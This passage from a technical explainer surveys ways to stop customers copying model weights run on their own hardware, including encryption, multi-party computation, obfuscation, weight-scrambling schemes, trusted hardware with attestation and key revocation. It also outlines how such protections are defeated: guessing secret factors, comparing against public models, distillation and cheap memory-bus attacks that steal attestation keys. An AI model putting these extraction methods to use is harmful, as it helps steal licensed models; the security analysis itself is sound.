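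Without encryption, an H100 can read all 16 GB of Llama-3-8B's weights from its memory in about 5 milliseconds, which is close to the minimum time for such a pass. Encryption therefore makes the pass roughly 10,000 times slower, or more. The pass covers only the prompt. The model then generates its answer one token at a time, and each token requires more encrypted computation.

### Whose secrets homomorphic encryption keeps

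The systems in the table protect the user's prompt from the company that runs the model, but they don't protect the weights from the user. Fan and colleagues keep the weights unencrypted on the server and treat them as public. *Cerium* (2025) and *FHEON* (2025) also leave the weights on the server unencrypted. *FHEON* mentions that a version with encrypted weights is possible but doesn't pursue it.

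*Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) describes a design in which the client, who owns the data, sees the model's intermediate results at every nonlinear step. The paper acknowledges that a determined client could still extract the weights, although keeping them on a server "may deter casual copying".

A publisher that wants to protect a model on a customer's computer needs the opposite arrangement, in which the weights are encrypted. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) lists this as one of two common set-ups. Running a model this way would take longer than the times in the table, because multiplying two encrypted numbers takes more computation than multiplying an encrypted number by an ordinary one.

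Encryption would also make the model much larger. *Cachemir* (2026) describes a system for generating text under encryption. In its test settings, an encrypted block holds 32,768 numbers and consists of two polynomials with 65,536 coefficients each. If every coefficient takes the full 1,763 bits, the block takes up about 29 MB, or 880 bytes per number, compared with 2 bytes in an ordinary model file. At that rate, Llama-3-8B would grow from 16 GB to about 7 TB. A careful design could store the weights in smaller blocks, but the encrypted weights would still be much larger than the originals.

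Faster hardware and better software may solve these problems. A harder problem is that the model's answer is encrypted with the same key as the weights. If the publisher gives the customer this key, the customer can decrypt the weights. If the publisher keeps it, the customer must send back every result for decryption and can't work offline.

A dishonest customer could also send back a piece of the encrypted model and pretend it was an answer. Published systems usually rule this out by assuming that everyone is "honest but curious", meaning that they follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from it. That assumption is reasonable for a hospital, but a publisher that can't make it would need proof that each result was a genuine answer, which would add to the cost. For most publishers, running the model on their own server would be simpler.

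### Splitting a model between several parties

Multi-party computation divides secret numbers into shares and gives each share to a different party. Suppose a weight is 3, and the publisher splits it into 10 and −7. For an input of 2, one party computes 10 × 2 = 20 and the other computes −7 × 2 = −14. The results add to 6, which is the correct answer (3 × 2), although neither party knows the weight. Real systems pick shares at random from a huge range, so a single share reveals nothing about the weight.

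Multiplying by a known input is easy, but when the inputs are also secret or the model applies a nonlinear function, the parties usually have to exchange messages. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) describes nonlinear functions as notoriously resource-intensive and notes that one recent system runs orders of magnitude slower than ordinary inference.

*FuseFSS* (2026) tested BERT-large, an older and fairly small model, with two parties using one GPU each. Its method took 25.7% less time than the best earlier system of its kind. The parties also need fresh keys for each inference, and the method made these about 24% smaller. For models that use only some of their parts for each token, *SecMoE* (2026) reports speed-ups of 1.3 to 16.1 times over two earlier systems.

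These savings are useful, but the parties must not collude. A local user who gets all the shares can add them up, so the publisher, or someone it trusts, has to hold one share and take part in every run. *SecMoE* works this way, with the input on the client's computer and the weights on the server.

*SLIP-SEC* (2025) studies a version designed to protect models from theft, in which a trusted and an untrusted computer each hold part of the weights and run the model together. If the computers simply exchanged intermediate results, whoever controls the untrusted one could work out the hidden weights of a linear layer from its inputs and outputs, using ordinary algebra. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, 4,096 suitable examples would be enough. *SLIP-SEC* adds a preparatory stage to prevent this, and proves that an untrusted party who follows the protocol can't steal the model if the initial split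 meets certain conditions. The theorem covers multilayer perceptrons, which are simpler than today's language models, and the trusted computer still has to be available.

### Program obfuscation and the 2001 impossibility result

Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it still works but nobody can understand it. If a publisher could obfuscate a language model perfectly, customers could run it offline and get readable answers without being able to read the weights.

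Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, give an exact definition of this ideal. The paper is the full version of work they first presented in 2001. An obfuscator O turns a program P into a new program O(P) that meets two conditions:

- O(P) computes the same function as P.
- Anything that someone can efficiently compute from O(P), they could also efficiently compute by giving P inputs and seeing its outputs.

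The second condition makes O(P) a "virtual black box", meaning that having its code is no more useful than being able to give the program inputs and see its outputs.

Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can do this for all programs, assuming that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, on which most of cryptography depends). They did so by constructing a family of efficient programs. Anyone who has an efficient program that computes the same function as a member of this family can efficiently reconstruct that member's original source code. But someone who can only choose inputs for a randomly chosen member and see its outputs can't efficiently reconstruct its code, or even tell a certain bit of it from a random one, except with negligible probability.

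A simpler version of the proof uses two programs, C and D, and two long secret numbers, α and β. Program C returns β if its input is α, and 0 otherwise. Program D takes another program as its input, runs it on α and returns 1 if the result is β. Someone who has C's code can feed it to D and get 1, however garbled the code is. Someone who can only give C inputs and see its outputs will almost certainly get only zeros, and so can't tell C from a program that always returns 0. The code therefore reveals something that trying inputs doesn't. The full proof combines C and D into one program.

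The result also covers obfuscators that may take unlimited time and those whose output matches the original program on most runs but not all. Under widely believed assumptions, it even holds for constant-depth threshold circuits, whose parts resemble simple artificial neurons. Being a restricted kind of program is therefore not enough to exempt a neural network from the result.

### What the result leaves open

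Barak and colleagues acknowledge that their programs are "somewhat contrived". The proof shows that no method can obfuscate every program, but not that any particular language model is impossible to obfuscate. They also suggest two weaker kinds of obfuscation that might be possible and useful.

One of these, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), has become a major research topic. It guarantees that if two programs of the same size compute the same function, nobody can feasibly tell which one an obfuscated version came from. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) notes that, for efficient obfuscators, this is equivalent to the best obfuscation possible, meaning that the obfuscated program reveals no more than any other program of similar size that computes the same function.

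Even the best possible obfuscation won't hide a model's weights if every reasonably small program that gives the model's answers also reveals those weights. We don't know whether this is true of language models.

Obfuscation currently takes too many computing resources for any practical use. In some early constructions, the size of the obfuscated program grew with the original size s as s^10.92, which later work reduced to s^5. For s = 100, ignoring constant factors, this reduces the size from about 10^22 to 10^10. Recent constructions are much more efficient in theory, and *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) removed one of the main bottlenecks.

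Working software still handles only tiny circuits. *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, a podcast write-up about the Machina iO project, reports that obfuscating a circuit with 4-bit inputs can take more than six hours and produce a 50 GB file. The project's roadmap, PSE's *Machina iO*, sets a target of at least 64-bit inputs and lists the work as 10% complete. A 128-token prompt for Llama-3-8B contains more than 2,000 bits, and the model itself is far larger than these circuits.

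Obfuscation could also let a customer read the output of a homomorphically encrypted model without getting the key. The customer would run the encrypted model, then pass the result to a small obfuscated program that contains the key and decrypts the result only if it is a genuine answer. The publisher would have to obfuscate only this program, not the whole model, but the program's input would still be an encrypted block far larger than 64 bits.

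Even perfect obfuscation would leave the customer with a working copy. Without readable weights, the customer would find it hard to fine-tune the model or remove its safeguards, but could still give someone else a copy of the obfuscated program.

### Removing the most important weights

Other researchers accept that users can read whatever is on their computers and try to make the model file useless without a key. The file contains ordinary numbers, so programs can compute with them at close to normal speed. But some are missing or wrong, and the key restores them.

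*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scheme called AdaLoc, which ranks a network's neurons by the total size of their weights and replaces the weights of the top 5% with zeros. The removed weights are the key, and an authorised user puts them back to restore the original model.

In tests by Wang and colleagues, models without the key did little better than guessing. An image classifier's accuracy on a task with 100 categories fell from 81.4% to 1.2%, and a BERT model that sorted news stories into four categories fell from 87.2% to 25.3%. Their theoretical explanation is that zeroing the largest 5% of the weights in each of L layers multiplies the main term in an upper bound on how much the output varies by at most 0.95^L, which is about 0.08 for 50 layers. But a model whose output varies less isn't necessarily useless, so the evidence that the lock works comes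 from the experiments.

AdaLoc's main advantage is that it still works after the model is updated. The publisher fine-tunes only the key weights, so it can send customers a new key instead of the whole model. Wang and colleagues compared AdaLoc with three older schemes by fine-tuning locked models on new tasks. On one image task, unauthorised users reached 80% to 93% accuracy after the update under the older schemes, but only 10%, the level of chance, under AdaLoc.

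Updating so few weights can make the model less accurate for paying customers. On a test of classifying the sentiment of tweets, one language model scored 66.2% with AdaLoc and 74.5% with full fine-tuning. Most image models did about as well with either method. The key is also large. For Qwen3-32B, the 65.6 GB model in the encryption tests described earlier, a key made of 5% of the weights would take up about 3.3 GB, compared with 32 bytes for a normal encryption key.

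Wang and colleagues then tried to repair locked models by fine-tuning them on up to 20% of the original kind of data. Accuracy recovered to 28.3%, 26.6% and 6.1% on three image tasks, compared with 92.6%, 91.3% and 88.9% for authorised users. The lock held up fairly well, but they tested only this kind of attack and relied on an earlier analysis for the others. They also did not test a modern text-generating model.

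None of this stops an authorised user from copying the model. On an ordinary computer, putting the missing weights back creates the complete model in memory, and the user can save it. Wang and colleagues therefore assume that trusted hardware protects the key.

### A small example of scaled weights

Song, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a scheme called KeyObf in *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning*. KeyObf multiplies some weights by secret factors and gives authorised users the numbers they need to undo this.

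A simple example is a network with one neuron in each of two layers. The first neuron multiplies its input by 2 and then applies ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with 0. The second neuron multiplies the result by 3. For an input of 1, the first neuron outputs 2 and the network outputs 6.

Scaling the first weight by 4 makes it 8. ReLU passes positive numbers through unchanged, so the first layer gives 8. The network then has to multiply by 1/4 to get back to 2. KeyObf splits this correction into two factors, here 1/2 and 1/2. It embeds one in the model file and gives the other only to authorised users.

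| | First weight | Factor in the file | Factor from the key | Second weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2 | None | None | 3 | 6 |
| Scrambled, with the key | 8 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 | 6 |
| Scrambled, without the key | 8 | 1/2 | Missing | 3 | 12 |

In a real network, the scheme does this in many places, so the errors build up and the answers become useless. Song and colleagues use scaling factors between 0.1 and 0.4 and key factors between 10 and 50. They encrypt the list of key factors separately for each customer, and the software that runs the model decrypts it with that customer's key.

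In tests on six image classifiers, the scheme left average accuracy for authorised users almost unchanged, at 71.38% instead of 71.39%. Average run time rose from 209 to 391 milliseconds. The key factors added only 0.33%, and other parts of the scrambling caused nearly all of the increase.

Adapting KeyObf to language models would take some work. Llama-3 uses a smoother function than ReLU, and scaling that function's input doesn't scale its output by the same factor. But one of the two branches in each block is linear, so a publisher could probably hide the scaling factors there.

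### What an authorised user can still learn

An authorised user of the small network has the first weight, 8, and both correction factors. Multiplying 8 by 1/2 and 1/2 gives the original weight, 2.

The user can copy the model without finding the original weights. A network with weights 8 and 3/4 gives the same output as the original for every input and needs no key. In general, someone who knows the factors in the key can build them into the weights and save an ordinary working model. Song and colleagues exclude this from their threat model by assuming that authorised users follow the rules and don't share their keys.

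Each customer has a different key, but every key unlocks the same list of factors. If one customer leaks the list, anyone with the model file can use the model, and the model's publisher can't tell from the list who leaked it. Song and colleagues leave revoking keys to future work.

Customers without the key factors can learn a good deal too. Song and colleagues used a tool that monitors a model as it runs, and extracted 48.9% of the weights both with and without the factors. They also tested how hard the factors are to guess. The attacker had one labelled image from each of 100 categories, knew the range of possible factors and could try 2,000 combinations. An attempt succeeded if the model regained 90% of its original accuracy.

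| Number of secret factors | Successful attempts | Average accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 3 | 71.1% |
| 10 | 3 of 3 | 68.2% |
| 22 | 1 of 3 | 63.9% |
| 44 | 0 of 3 | 52.6% |
| 88 | 0 of 3 | 7.2% |
| 352 | 0 of 3 | 1.9% |

Finding the single factor took only 53 tries. Guessing a factor is easier than guessing an encryption key because an approximate value is good enough. In the version attacked, the model still worked reasonably well when all the factors were up to about 3% too high or 5% too low, so about 20 well-spaced guesses would cover the whole range for one factor. Ten independent factors would need about 20^10, or 10 trillion, blind guesses, yet the attack succeeded within 2,000. Each try showed whether the attack was getting closer, whereas a wrong key for a properly encrypted file gives no such hint.

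The results for 88 or more factors are encouraging, but 2,000 tries is a small number. Someone who has the file can make millions of attempts in private and study the network's internal values as well as its accuracy. The experiment shows that this search failed, but not how much effort a better one would need.

Scrambling is weaker still if the model is a fine-tuned version of a public one. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so an attacker can estimate the secret factors by comparing the two models. If a weight is 2 in the public model and 8.04 in the scrambled one, the factor is probably about 4. AdaLoc is less vulnerable to this comparison. It confines all later changes to the key, so a locked version of a public model contains no new weights. But an attacker can still recover the whole public model by filling the gaps with its weights.

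Scrambling therefore doesn't refute the premise that whoever controls a computer can read what is usable on it. Like ordinary encryption, it can make a leaked file much less useful to people who never had the key. Its advantage over encryption is that the complete original weights need not appear in memory, which may slow a curious but not very determined customer.

### Learning from a model's answers

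Even if a publisher managed to hide the weights completely, customers would still see the model's answers. They could record its answers to many prompts and train their own model to respond in the same way, which is called distillation.

A single answer is enough to copy the small network above. Someone who knows its design and sees that an input of 1 gives 6 can build a network with weights 1 and 6. This copy matches the original for every input, although the person who built it never learned that the original weights were 2 and 3.

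A language model has billions of weights, and an imitation will usually be less reliable on subjects that its training prompts didn't cover, but it can still be useful. In 2023, researchers at Stanford trained the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples written with the help of an OpenAI model. The resulting model, Alpaca, followed instructions in much the same style as OpenAI's model, though it was far smaller and made many mistakes.

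The encryption systems described above aren't designed to prevent someone from copying a model through its outputs. *Cerium* leaves model stealing out of its threat model because the client receives the outputs. *Efficient Decoding Methods* says that protection against extraction needs a separate mechanism, such as differential privacy, which adds carefully measured noise. Too much noise would also make the answers worse for honest customers. The virtual black box has the same limit by definition, since it hides only what people couldn't have learned by querying the model.

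Training a new model to imitate a protected model's answers is the closest equivalent to the analog hole, which lets someone copy a protected film by pointing a camera at the screen. The camera captures the whole film at slightly lower quality, but a collection of answers captures only the abilities that someone thought to test. Imitation also takes computing power and well-chosen prompts, so it deters more people than copying a file does.

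Running the model locally makes it easier to imitate. A company that hosts a model can notice when a customer asks millions of questions, and slow down or close the account. A customer who runs the model on their own computer can ask as many questions as the hardware allows without the publisher knowing.

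## Running weights in hardware the user cannot inspect

A local user may not control the whole computer if it contains trusted hardware. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor designed to keep code and data hidden from the machine's owner and operating system. While a model runs in a TEE, its weights still exist there in readable form, but the owner's other programs can't reach them.

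### How the hardware hides a model

On servers with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, a model can run in a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system and programs. The processor encrypts whatever the virtual machine writes to main memory, using a key that stays inside the chip, and decrypts the data when the virtual machine reads it back. An administrator who copies the memory gets only encrypted data. The server's owner can still switch it off, disconnect it from the network or delete its files.

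Attestation gives a remote publisher evidence that the protection is in place. When the virtual machine starts, the processor computes a hash, called a measurement, of the software being loaded. The hardware then signs a report containing the measurement with a protected private key, and a certificate from the chip's maker shows that the key is genuine.

Large language models also need a GPU. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have offered a protected mode, called confidential computing, since the Hopper generation. The GPU starts in this mode, produces its own attestation report and exchanges only encrypted data with the CPU.

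Sources disagree about whether the weights are encrypted in GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, say they are. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, say the memory is unencrypted but sits behind a firewall that blocks outside access. They base this on an analysis by Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), who describe parts of NVIDIA's system as proprietary and undocumented. A publisher who relies on this hardware has to trust the chipmakers instead of the machine's owner, and outsiders can check only some of the chipmakers' claims.

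### Releasing a key to one approved program

Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* gives the example of a company that has spent millions of dollars training a specialised model and wants to license it for use on a customer's machines without letting the customer copy it.

In September 2026, the company OPAQUE released an open standard for this situation, the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM). Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes it as a developer preview with a specification, a software kit and a public test suite. *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, an Agentic AI Foundation article by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, explains more of the design.

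The publisher first encrypts the weights and prepares a manifest. This file identifies the weights and lists the software measurements and hardware evidence that the publisher will accept. The publisher signs it together with a custodian, who runs the key broker. When the customer starts the model, the following happens:

1. The program that will run the model asks the broker for a challenge, a fresh value that the broker will accept only once.
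2. The program creates a temporary pair of keys, called transport keys. The private one stays inside the protected environment.
3. The processor signs a report that ties together the challenge, the measurement of the software and the public transport key. If the manifest requires a GPU, the program supplies a report from the GPU too.
4. The broker checks the signatures and follows the certificates back to the chipmaker. It also checks that nobody has revoked them, that the report answers the current challenge and that the measurement is on the approved list.
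5. The broker encrypts the model's key with the public transport key and sends it back. Engineers call this sealing the key.
6. The program opens the sealed key with its private transport key and decrypts the weights in protected memory.

Each check blocks a different trick:

| What a dishonest customer might try | What stops it |
|---|---|
| Sending an old report from an approved machine | The single-use challenge |
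| Running altered software that saves the weights | The measurement |
| Passing on a report from someone else's approved machine | The key is sealed to that machine's transport key |
| Supplying a manifest with looser rules | The broker accepts only a manifest it has already fixed |
| Signing a false report with a stolen hardware key | Nothing, until someone discovers the theft and revokes the key |

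Key brokers used with file formats such as CryptoTensors also release keys only under certain conditions, but a customer can make an ordinary computer falsely report that it meets them. With attestation, the customer would have to defeat the hardware to fake that report.

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes much the same procedure, except that the broker passes the evidence to a separate attestation service. That service can have Intel or NVIDIA verify reports from their own hardware, so a chipmaker's server may have to be available before a customer can start a model.

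### What the approval leaves out

A measurement identifies software but doesn't show that it is safe. Siddique points out that an approved program with a function for exporting weights still has that function inside the protected environment. The two commands that make an unprotected copy of a CryptoTensors model would work there too if the publisher approved software that let users run them. The publisher therefore has to remove such functions before approving the program. NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle* recommends leaving out unnecessary software and disabling the interactive tools that administrators normally use.

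The measurement can also miss programs that start later. Confidential AI runs customers' software in containers, packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run, and many containers can share one confidential machine. The hardware measures the machine when it starts, before anyone knows which containers will run on it, so two containers can have the same attestation. Without a further check, one could collect a key meant for the other, so Confidential AI had to add a way to identify each container.

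### How far OPAQUE has tested its standard

The reference software passed all 91 checks in OPAQUE's public test suite, which are divided into four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10. The checks cover manifest signatures, key release, key handling while a model runs, and records for models derived from other models. But the attestation evidence and the certificates at the top of the chain are synthetic, meaning that software generated them for the test. The suite doesn't verify GPU signatures.

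Siddique also ran a small public example in which the broker released a placeholder key for an approved measurement and refused it for a different one. The broker and the program requesting the key ran on the same computer, without protected hardware or a real model. These results show that the software makes the right decision given known inputs, but not that the system would prevent a customer from getting the weights.

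OPAQUE says it has separately run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers hosted by Azure and Google Cloud. It also says that two independent builds of its software kit produced identical output across 5,948 files. The hardware runs are better evidence that the parts work together. However, cloud companies guard their buildings, so a successful run there is weak evidence that the system would withstand a customer who keeps the server on their own premises and has months to attack it.

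### Protecting the customer and protecting the model

Anthropic distinguishes three parties in confidential inference, which are the model's owner, the data's owner and the company that provides the computers. Most confidential computing services protect the first two from the third. For example, a law firm might rent a server and run an open-weight model on confidential documents. The weights are public, so only the documents need protection. The firm chooses the software and checks the attestation, and the cloud company can't read the documents in memory.

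Siddique says OPAQUE's standard is meant to do the reverse: "WCM protects the model from the customer." A hospital that runs a licensed diagnostic model in its own building owns the data and operates the server. So the party the publisher wants to keep out has physical access to the server and can choose when to switch it on and what to connect to it.

The same installation can serve other people's interests too. In *From Trust Assumptions to Trust Evidence*, Trzupek describes an MRI scanner that runs a diagnostic model. The hospital wants to keep patients' scans from the model's maker, and the regulator wants to know that the scanner runs the approved version. Attestation could help with both. But many scanners are years old and lack the necessary hardware, so Trzupek's company, DigiCert, proposes weaker evidence for them, such as a record of the software each scanner loads at startup.

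Protecting the model also creates a risk for the hospital, which has to run a program it can't inspect. NVIDIA acknowledges that a model owner's software might contain malicious code or try to break out of its protected environment. The hospital can reduce the risk by restricting which data goes in and blocking connections to outside servers, although it must leave open the connection to the key broker.

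Some companies already sell models this way. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* reports that Dell and SpaceXAI use its hardware to protect proprietary weights in customers' own data centres, and that Deepgram and Fortanix do the same for voice models.

### The cost in speed

Recent measurements of the slowdown differ widely. Each one below compares the same hardware with confidential computing on and off. The B200, B300 and RTX Pro 6000 belong to Blackwell, the generation after Hopper.

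| GPU | Work | Loss of speed | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | Answering prompts, well-configured software | About 1–3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B200 | Answering prompts, standard software | About 30–40% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s | Training | About 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B300 | Answering prompts | 13–27% | Yin and Wang |
| RTX Pro 6000 | Answering prompts | About 10% | Yin and Wang |

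The GPU computes almost as fast as before. In one of Yin and Wang's tests, a large matrix multiplication on a B300 ran at 99.8% of its normal speed. Most of the delay comes from communication between the CPU and the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) notes that earlier research on Hopper GPUs also found these transfers to be an important source of delay.

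Protection slows software most when it sends the GPU many small instructions. Asad and Grunseid found that each instruction took 15.7 microseconds to send with protection on and 3.45 with it off. They then simulated one step of text generation, which used about 181 instructions. With protection on, the step took 2.41 times as long when they sent the instructions one by one, but only 4% longer when they recorded the whole sequence in advance and sent it as one unit.

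Yin and Wang cut the time needed to load a 120-billion-parameter model from 287 seconds with the usual software to 8.4 seconds by rewriting the loading program for protected GPUs. In one text-generation test, they also recovered more than half of the lost speed by changing a single setting.

All four researchers work for companies that sell confidential computing, and Yin and Wang ran most of their B300 tests only once. Still, the large differences between standard and adjusted software suggest that a careful company could keep the slowdown to a few per cent for many uses. A customer who installs standard software could easily lose a quarter of the server's capacity.

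### Which machines can do this

NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential-container design list H100 and H200 data-centre systems. The RTX Pro 6000 that Yin and Wang tested is a server card with 96 GB of memory. NVIDIA's GeForce gaming cards, which many people use to run models at home, don't offer confidential computing. Ordinary desktop computers also lack TDX and SEV-SNP, which are features of server processors.

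Phones and laptops often have a smaller protected area, which typically holds data such as encryption keys and fingerprints. It can keep a 32-byte key secret, but it is far too small and slow to run a large language model. A publisher who required full protection would therefore exclude nearly everyone who runs models at home.

### Protecting only part of a model

Some researchers have tried to work around the small size of the protected area. They run most of the computation on an ordinary GPU, but scramble the weights so that the model works only with help from the protected hardware.

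*TransLinkGuard* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists four properties that such a design should have. A copied model should remain protected, the hardware should authorise each request separately, the user shouldn't be able to work out the weights by watching the model run, and the delay should be negligible. The paper argues that earlier methods failed to combine all four.

Scrambling the order of the weights can work as follows. Suppose part of a model multiplies two inputs by 2 and 3 and adds the results. For inputs of 1 and 10, the answer is 2 + 30 = 32. The publisher swaps the weights in the file, so a copy run without the protected hardware calculates 3 + 20 = 23. On an authorised device, the hardware swaps the inputs to match, and the answer is again 32.

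The inputs to a layer with 4,096 of them can be arranged in so many orders that the total has about 13,000 digits, far too many for anyone to try. But the design must also hide what the protected hardware does, because a user who could compare the numbers going in with those coming out would see the order immediately.

CoreGuard, a 2024 system, uses this general approach. According to *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), CoreGuard aims to protect a language model's general abilities, which a thief could otherwise adapt to new tasks. It is meant to reduce traffic to the protected hardware by letting one correction carry through to later layers. DistilLock, from 2025, is for customers who want to train a small model on private data using a publisher's large one. The large model runs on the customer's device, and the customer can use its answers but isn't supposed to see its weights.

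Like scaled weights, reordered ones are easier to recover if the protected model is a fine-tuned version of a public one. If the public model has weights of 2.01 and 2.98 and the scrambled one has 3 and 2, an attacker can easily guess the original order. Hiding the similarity takes a more complicated transformation, which may leave other clues. ArrowCloak, a related design, hides the directions of groups of weights. In August 2026, *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* described how to break ArrowCloak by exploiting low-rank structure, patterns that let a large table of numbers be rebuilt from a much smaller set.

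The attack on ArrowCloak may not work on CoreGuard or DistilLock, which scramble weights differently, but it is a reason for caution about all such designs. The user keeps the scrambled weights permanently and can try new attacks as researchers publish them, while the publisher can't improve the scrambling of a file the user already has. With full protection, the user has only an encrypted file, and comparing it with a public model won't reveal the key.

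### Physical attacks on the hardware

In autumn 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat these protections cheaply, using attacks that observe the traffic between the processor and its memory. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built theirs for less than $1,000 with second-hand parts.

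*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* compares two of the attacks:

| | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|
| Made public | 30 September 2025 | 28 October 2025 |
| Memory | DDR4, an older type | DDR5, the newer type |
| Equipment | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Time | Under 45 minutes | About 15 minutes |
| What it exposed | A key for signing Intel attestations | Intel attestation keys, and secrets from protected programs on Intel and AMD servers |

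The Intel keys came from machines that Intel's system still rated as fully trusted and up to date. Chuang and colleagues used them to pass NVIDIA's attestation while running GPU programs without any protection. They could also present a GPU report from another computer as their own. The systems they broke include dstack, the software Yin and Wang used to start protected machines in their speed tests.

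The chipmakers don't regard these attacks as failures of their products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks of this type are outside what the technology is meant to stop. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and says AMD plans no fix. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated it can't change the memory encryption in current processors with an update. In their 2026 conference poster, they expect this type of attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

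The chipmakers' position is reasonable for a law firm that rents a server from a large cloud company, because an attacker would have to get past guards and cameras, attach equipment to the right machine and leave unnoticed. It is much less reassuring for a publisher whose model runs on a customer's own server in the customer's building. The customer can open the server at any time, and $1,000 is very little compared with the value of a model that cost millions to train. A hospital probably would not try to extract the model, but a competitor might buy a licence for that purpose.

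### Why a valid signature can't reveal a stolen key

A digital signature depends only on the message and the private key. Call the hardware's private key *sk*, its public key *pk* and the attestation report *r*. The hardware produces the signature

s = Sign(sk, r)

and the broker tests whether Verify(pk, r, s) comes out as valid. Anyone else who has *sk* can also produce a signature that passes. The calculation gives the right result on a laptop just as it does inside a protected chip, and the broker sees only the result.

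A fresh challenge doesn't stop a thief, who can request one from the broker, put it in a false report with an approved measurement and their own transport key, and sign the report with the stolen key. The broker would find a genuine certificate, a valid signature, the right challenge and approved software, so it would seal the model's key to the thief's transport key.

Each Intel processor has its own signing identity, so one stolen key compromises only that identity. But a verifier can't tell that a compromised key signed a report, so a single physical attack can undermine trust in the whole system (Keysight, 2025). One stolen identity may be enough to expose a publisher's model, because a thief who obtains the model's key once can decrypt the weights and share them.

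The broker can reject a stolen key once the chipmaker revokes its certificate, but someone has to discover the theft first. A stricter broker could accept only a list of processors known to be in secure buildings. Chuang and colleagues report that some operators have begun to use such lists or to check where the hardware is.

Intel has also published a method, Platform Ownership Endorsement, that lets a machine's operator sign a statement that it controls a particular processor. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* calls it the most important near-term development, although Intel had not yet released the tools. The method would help a publisher who trusts an independent data centre, but it would not help much if the operator is the customer, because the customer would be vouching for its own building.

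A publisher worried about physical attacks may therefore have to require the customer to use a third party's data centre. This still keeps the customer's data away from the publisher, but the customer no longer has the model on its own premises.

### Withdrawing a key

OPAQUE's standard lets the publisher require the program to renew its authorisation at a set interval. If it doesn't, it must stop answering and wipe the key from memory. An ordinary key broker, by contrast, can't stop a server that is already running the model.

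Suppose a publisher sets the renewal interval at 24 hours and a hospital's server renews at 9 a.m. each day. At 10 a.m. on Monday, the publisher discovers that the model makes dangerous errors and tells the broker to refuse renewals. The server keeps working until 9 a.m. on Tuesday, 23 hours later. If the publisher had acted at 8 a.m. on Monday, the server would have stopped at 9 a.m. that day. For withdrawals at random times, the average delay is 12 hours.

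If someone had extracted the weights the previous Friday and saved them on another computer, that copy would not need the broker's permission to run, so it would still work on Tuesday and afterward. The publisher may not know it exists. A shorter interval would stop the hospital's server sooner but would not affect the extracted copy.

A shorter interval also makes honest customers more dependent on the broker. With the schedule above, a broker failure at 9 a.m. could shut down the hospital's model even though the publisher had not withdrawn it. The server could instead try to renew every hour and receive permission for the next 24 hours each time. The model would then keep running through a broker failure of almost 23 hours, but a deliberate withdrawal would take 23 to 24 hours to take effect.

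The protected program also needs a clock that the customer can't turn back, or it might never detect that its permission has expired. Siddique warns that developers have to connect renewal to the program that answers prompts and to a suitable time source. They also have to make sure the program erases the key, since marking it as expired doesn't remove it from memory. The program has to erase the decrypted weights too, because if it still has them it can run the model without the key.

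Stopping a model suddenly can be dangerous. Trzupek points out that a model that shuts down after signs of tampering may be useful in an office but could endanger a patient in an MRI scanner. DigiCert proposes checking permission when the scanner starts and between procedures, and preparing a safe way to continue with reduced functions. A publisher who withdraws a faulty medical model would need similar arrangements, even if they let the model run a little longer.

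### What the user gives up

Many people choose open-weight models to be free of the publisher's control. An open letter published by Microsoft (2026) describes open-weight models as ones that anyone can "download, inspect, modify, and run on their own infrastructure". A model locked to protected hardware may run on the customer's infrastructure, but the customer can't inspect its weights, make a 4-bit version for a smaller machine or remove a refusal that blocks legitimate work. The model also stops working if the publisher goes out of business and nobody keeps the key broker running.

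DigiCert's design lets a customer's staff fine-tune the model inside the protected environment, where the system signs and records each new version. But the publisher decides which tools they may use and whether they may export the result. Researchers who want to study how the model works internally would also need the publisher's permission.

Companies that sell this technology reply that it is meant for models that would otherwise stay closed. NVIDIA says that using a model through the publisher's API keeps the weights safe but requires a company to send its data away, while open weights let the company keep its data private but leave the publisher unable to protect the model. Confidential computing is supposed to protect both the weights and the data. A hospital that may not send patients' records to an outside server could then use a model whose publisher would never release the weights.

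This is a good answer for that hospital, which gets a better model without giving up any freedom it had before. It doesn't answer the objection if publishers start locking models they would otherwise have released openly. Users could then no longer inspect or modify the weights, and home users usually couldn't run the model at all, because their computers lack the required hardware.

Users can also use the same hardware without accepting a locked model. Someone who rents a protected server can load an open-weight model, choose the software and keep the cloud company from reading the prompts. The hardware then enforces the user's choices, and the user can still download the weights and run them elsewhere.

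## Limiting what a local user can change

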